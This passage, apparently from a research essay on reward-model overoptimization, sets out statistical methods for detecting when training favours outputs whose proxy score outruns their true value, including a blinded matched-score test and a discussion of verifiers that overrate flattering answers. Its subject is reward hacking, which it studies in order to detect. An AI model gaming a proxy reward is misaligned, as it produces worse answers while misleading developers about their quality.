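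Both methods also need a value for r. Liu and colleagues tried several and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen value ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin. This treats r as a setting, but it is a property of the proxy, and the guarantee depends on getting it right. They suggest estimating r from graded base outputs when these are available. If V and U are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.71, grading 200 outputs gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.63 to 0.77, and a cautious developer could use the lower end.

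### What optimized outputs reveal about the base

Outside researchers often have access only to the trained model. Suppose they grade its answers to one prompt and find a correlation of −0.82 between true value and error. Whether this is evidence against the two being independent under the base distribution depends on how the model was optimized.

In the standard normal example, if V and X are independent in the base distribution and the developer keeps the top 1% of outputs by score, V and X have a correlation of −0.82 among the kept outputs. If that correlation were zero instead, and V and X were jointly normal with equal variance at the base, their base correlation would have to be +0.82. If the policy is an exact exponential tilt of the base distribution, independent V and X stay uncorrelated, so a correlation of −0.82 would be strong evidence that they were already dependent.

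When the weight function is known and never zero, dividing by it recovers the base distribution. For any quantity h,

E₀[h] = E_π[h / w(U)] / E_π[1 / w(U)].

This works well only if the policy hasn't moved far from the base distribution, because the few low-scoring outputs in the sample must represent a large part of that distribution. In the standard normal example with exponential tilting at β = 2, 100 optimized outputs are equivalent to about 61 base outputs. At β = 0.53, it takes about 1,200 optimized outputs to match one base output.

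Testing independence doesn't require this step if the tilting is exact. Exact tilting and its reverse both preserve independence, so V and X are independent after tilting if and only if they were independent before. Researchers can therefore test the optimized outputs directly, with the advantage that many more of them have high scores than in a base sample.

For best-of-N, the denominator of the reweighted estimate is unreliable even at N = 2, because 1/w has infinite variance. A developer who still has the rejected outputs can avoid this problem, because all N draws together are an ordinary sample from the base distribution.

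A hard threshold destroys information about the base distribution that reweighting cannot recover. For example, two fair, independent dice have ten equally likely outcomes that total 9 or more. A pair of linked dice could produce the same ten outcomes with equal probability and show two ones otherwise. If only totals of 9 or more are kept, the remaining outcomes have the same distribution in both cases, so reweighting them cannot distinguish the two pairs.

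The survivors can still provide evidence against independence. For any level a, every output with V above a and X above t − a passes the threshold t, so selection removes nothing from this group. If V and X are independent in the base distribution, they must also be independent within the group, so a clear correlation there would refute independence at the base. In the standard normal example with the top 1%, setting a to half the threshold leaves a quarter of the survivors. The correlation within that quarter should be zero, even though it is −0.82 among all the survivors.

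### Comparing outputs with equal scores

All these inferences assume that optimization was score-only, which may not be true of gradient training. A developer with both models can test this assumption, without assuming that V and X are independent, by comparing trained and base outputs that have the same score. Score-only optimization leaves the distribution of true value at each score unchanged, so the two groups should have the same average true value.

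To run the test, the developer samples many base answers and some trained answers to each prompt, and scores them all with the proxy. Each trained answer is then paired with a base answer to the same prompt that has nearly the same score. Graders who don't know which model wrote which answer judge the true value of both. The average difference estimates

E_π[m_π(U) − m(U)],

the part of the trained model's average true value that comes from changes among outputs with equal scores.

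A negative difference means training favoured outputs with larger errors at the same score, and a positive one means it favoured better outputs. A difference near zero supports using graded base outputs to predict the trained model's true value. It doesn't show that V and X are independent, and gains at some scores could cancel losses at others, so the developer should compare several score ranges.

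The two answers in each pair must come from the same prompt. Even exact tilting changes the mix of prompts that produce a given score, so pooling answers across prompts could show a difference when none exists for any single prompt.

The test doesn't need many grades. In the standard normal example, if optimization was score-only, the difference within a pair has a standard deviation of 1, so 400 pairs give a standard error of 0.05. In the earlier example where error was three times as easy to raise as true value, the trained outputs were worse by 1.5 at every score, and a handful of pairs would reveal that difference.

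Finding base outputs with high enough scores is harder. If tilting has raised the average score to 3.77, only about one base output in 260 scores that high. With 10,000 base outputs per prompt, a developer could match roughly 85% of the trained outputs. For the rest, the developer could compare successive training checkpoints, whose scores overlap more. If each checkpoint has the same average true value at each score as the one before, training has probably not changed m in the range where their scores overlap.

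Gao and colleagues' comparison of reinforcement learning with best-of-N was a rough version of this test, since it matched average proxy scores instead of the scores of individual answers. Newer experiments already collect some of the necessary data. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies against one AI verifier and evaluated them with a panel of three judges from different model families. Scoring a large base sample with both the verifier and the panel would allow a matched comparison. Separate judges matter because a judge that shares the verifier's errors would overrate the same flattering answers, and the difference could then look close to zero even if training had made the answers worse.
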